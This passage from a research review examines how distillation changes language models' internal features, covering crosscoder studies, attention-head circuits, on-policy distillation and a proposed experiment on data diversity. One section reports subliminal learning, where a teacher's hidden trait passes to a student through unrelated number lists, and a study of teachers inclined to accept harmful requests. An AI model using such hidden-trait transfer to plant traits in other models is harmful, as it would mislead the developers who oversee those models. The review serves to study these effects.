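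Most latents mattered about equally to the base and distilled models. Those specific to the distilled model included some that activated when it checked a calculation or expressed doubt about an earlier step, often at the word "wait". Removing reasoning features made words such as "wait" and "therefore" less likely in the distilled models but had little effect on the base models. Strengthening one feature made a distilled model reason at great length about 5 − 1.

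They also measured how regularly the models encode relationships between words. If $E_a$ to $E_d$ are the activations for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", the four points should form a parallelogram, and the error is

$$\frac{\lVert E_a - E_b - E_c + E_d \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert E_a \rVert^2 + \lVert E_b \rVert^2 + \lVert E_c \rVert^2 + \lVert E_d \rVert^2}}$$

If the points are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the error is 0. It rises to 0.22 if "queen" moves to (1, 0.6).

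At 1.5 billion parameters, the base model generally had lower errors than the distilled one. At 14 billion, the distilled model had lower errors for every type of relationship tested. This is some evidence that teacher-written text can make a small model's representations less orderly and a larger model's more orderly. But the comparison includes only one pair of models at each size, has no control trained on human-written solutions, and uses word pairs that have little to do with the subject of the training.

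Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for changes in the attention heads of the same family of distilled models by mapping the circuits that the base and distilled models use on competition maths problems. After distillation, about two thirds of the base model's heads and all of its MLPs were still active. A substantial number of new heads were also active, mostly in the early and middle layers. So the student mostly built on what it already had, whereas the much smaller DistilGPT2 had lost parts of its teacher's circuit.

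One experiment tested whether the new heads matter by switching off five to ten at a time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in two competitions.

| Heads switched off | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New after distillation | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Active only in the base model | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |

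These results are less convincing than the circuit map suggests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. In the smaller model, removing heads that were supposedly inactive after distillation lowered AMC scores more than removing the new heads did. In the larger model, removing the new heads improved AIME scores.

The map also has a weakness because Park, Jeong and Kang traced each model's circuit on the opening of an answer in that model's own style. The distilled model typically starts with something like "Okay, so I have this problem", and the base model starts with a more formal sentence. Some of the "new" heads may therefore respond to the wording, and the base model might use them too if it read the same text.

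They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on written reasoning and mapped its circuit every 100 steps. About half of the new heads appeared by step 100, and most lasted to the end. In this model, switching off about ten of the new heads sharply reduced every score, often to nearly zero. But new components are not necessarily an improvement, because the fine-tuned model tended to replace short algebra with long detours and newly failed more problems than it newly solved.

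Training on teacher solutions can also remove features. Shi and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning added specialised latents and left a noticeable number of others that mattered almost only to the base model. Both effects were much smaller with reinforcement learning on the same problems. However, the learning rate for fine-tuning was 50 times as high, which could account for some of the difference.

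Baek and Tegmark, and Shi and colleagues, used a type of crosscoder whose sparsity penalty grows with the size of a latent's direction in each model. If a feature matters only slightly in one model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the latent's direction in that model to zero, which makes the feature look specific to the other model. Both studies may therefore overstate how many features distillation adds or removes.

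### Students that learn from their own attempts

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a type of crosscoder without this penalty to study on-policy distillation, now a common step in training reasoning models, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter student write its own solutions to maths problems and trained it with one of three teachers. For each teacher, they trained a crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student after distillation and the teacher.

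A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation for all three models, so it can't show which model is using the feature. Yu and colleagues therefore fed the activations of one version of the student into both student inputs, kept the teacher's input the same, and recorded which latents were active. They then repeated this with the other version and compared the results.

On 3 million tokens, the student neither gained nor lost any latent that was active at least ten times. Depending on the teacher, the activation frequency of 98.2% to 99.6% of the frequently used latents changed by less than 20%. One teacher had 42 latents that were largely unique to it and another had 30, and the student acquired none of them.

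Distillation mostly changed how often the student used its existing features. With the teacher that changed the student most, a feature for "wait" was active 35% less often after distillation, and the teacher used it 34% less often than the original student did. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often. These words tend to appear where the model selects what to try next, which is also where the teacher and student differed most.

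This result is limited in two ways. One teacher barely changed the student's predictions, so it is unsurprising that the features stayed the same. The student was also the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already been trained on text from R1. On-policy distillation may have added no reasoning features because the student already had them.

Yu and colleagues partly addressed this in a further experiment that started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They fine-tuned it on solutions written by a related 4-billion-parameter teacher, then continued with on-policy distillation. Training on the teacher's text also added no features and changed only how often the student used existing ones. Many of these changes involved conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation.

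These changes appear to explain why fine-tuning first helps. Average accuracy on three competitions was 18.6% with on-policy distillation alone and 21.9% with fine-tuning first. The researchers then added the corresponding feature changes directly to the activations of the student trained without fine-tuning, which raised its accuracy to 21.3%. Adding the same changes to randomly chosen features instead lowered its accuracy to 15.9%.

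Training on teacher-written solutions changed many features in one study and added none in another. Yu and colleagues suggest that their result differs because the text came from the same teacher and covered the same kind of problem as the later distillation. The teacher was also close to the student, which may have left the student with less to learn. The difference in crosscoders could also explain the different results. None of these experiments varied the diversity of the text.

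*Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) varied the number of maths questions while keeping the number of training updates and student attempts the same. A small pool of questions was enough for effective distillation, as measured by accuracy on six maths benchmarks. But a student can write many different solutions to the same question, so the text may not have narrowed as much as the pool of questions. Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the student's features.

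### Traits that diversity measures miss

The content of a synthetic dataset can look unrelated to what a student learns from it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those lists sometimes starts to favor cats in its answers too, although the training data never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning. It notes that researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o and in GPT-4.1, Qwen and Gemma models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the LoRA explanation harder to check for GPT models.

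Even if the effect is limited to LoRA, it shows that surface measures of a corpus can miss properties that affect the student. Lists from a cat-loving teacher and from an ordinary one could have the same number of distinct n-grams, compress equally well and get the same Vendi Score, yet produce different students. A researcher comparing synthetic datasets from different teachers could therefore attribute to diversity a difference caused by a teacher's hidden trait.

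*Imprinting* (2026) uses a design that makes such traits easier to isolate. Three versions of a teacher answered the same science and maths questions. One version was inclined to accept harmful requests and another to avoid them. The researchers kept only questions that every version could answer correctly and trained a separate student on each version's answers. Differences between the students therefore can't be explained by the questions or by the correctness of the answers.

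### A clean test of diversity

To test whether less diverse teacher text damages a student's features, researchers would reverse the design of *Imprinting*, keeping the teacher fixed and varying the range of its text. The teacher could answer 100,000 questions once each for the broad dataset, and 1,000 questions 100 times each for the narrow one. Researchers would trim both datasets to the same number of tokens, then train identical copies of the student on them with the same settings, showing each answer once. Any hidden trait of the teacher should be present in both datasets.

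The narrow set should be a random sample of the broad set's questions, and researchers should repeat the experiment with several samples. Otherwise, the narrow set's 1,000 questions might happen to be easier or concentrate on one subject. Checking that the answers in both sets are equally accurate would help separate the effect of diversity from the effect of answer quality.

This design varies the number of distinct problems. To test variety in wording, a separate pair of datasets could contain the same 100,000 questions, with answers in one style in the first dataset and in many styles in the second. The experiments with facts and templates suggest that these two kinds of diversity could have different effects on how concentrated a feature is.

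*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) already uses part of this design. It studies models with deliberately trained quirks, such as one related to Italian food. Some students trained only on a teacher's answers to prompts relevant to the quirk, while others also trained on an equal number of its answers to general prompts. The researchers chose versions of the students that showed the quirk about as often as the teacher did. This matching guards against a problem in Minder and colleagues' experiments, where adding ordinary text also made the models learn the intended facts less well. But the general answers increase the amount of training data as well as its variety. A clean test would replace half of the narrow answers with general ones.

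Two further comparisons would show whether an effect is specific to synthetic text:

| Comparison, with the same student and token count | What differs |
|---|---|
| Broad and narrow text from one teacher | Diversity |
| Broad and narrow human text on the same questions | Diversity, without a teacher |
| Human text with and without the teacher's probabilities | Imitation, without synthetic text |

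If narrow human answers do as much harm as narrow teacher answers, the problem is narrowness and not synthetic data as such. All the students should have the same architecture, so that none has fewer spare attention heads. Researchers should run full probes, few-latent probes and transfer tests on the same unfamiliar human text. They should repeat the training several times per dataset and train new sparse autoencoders for each student. Testing each student on text in its own style would repeat the problem with the attention-head maps.
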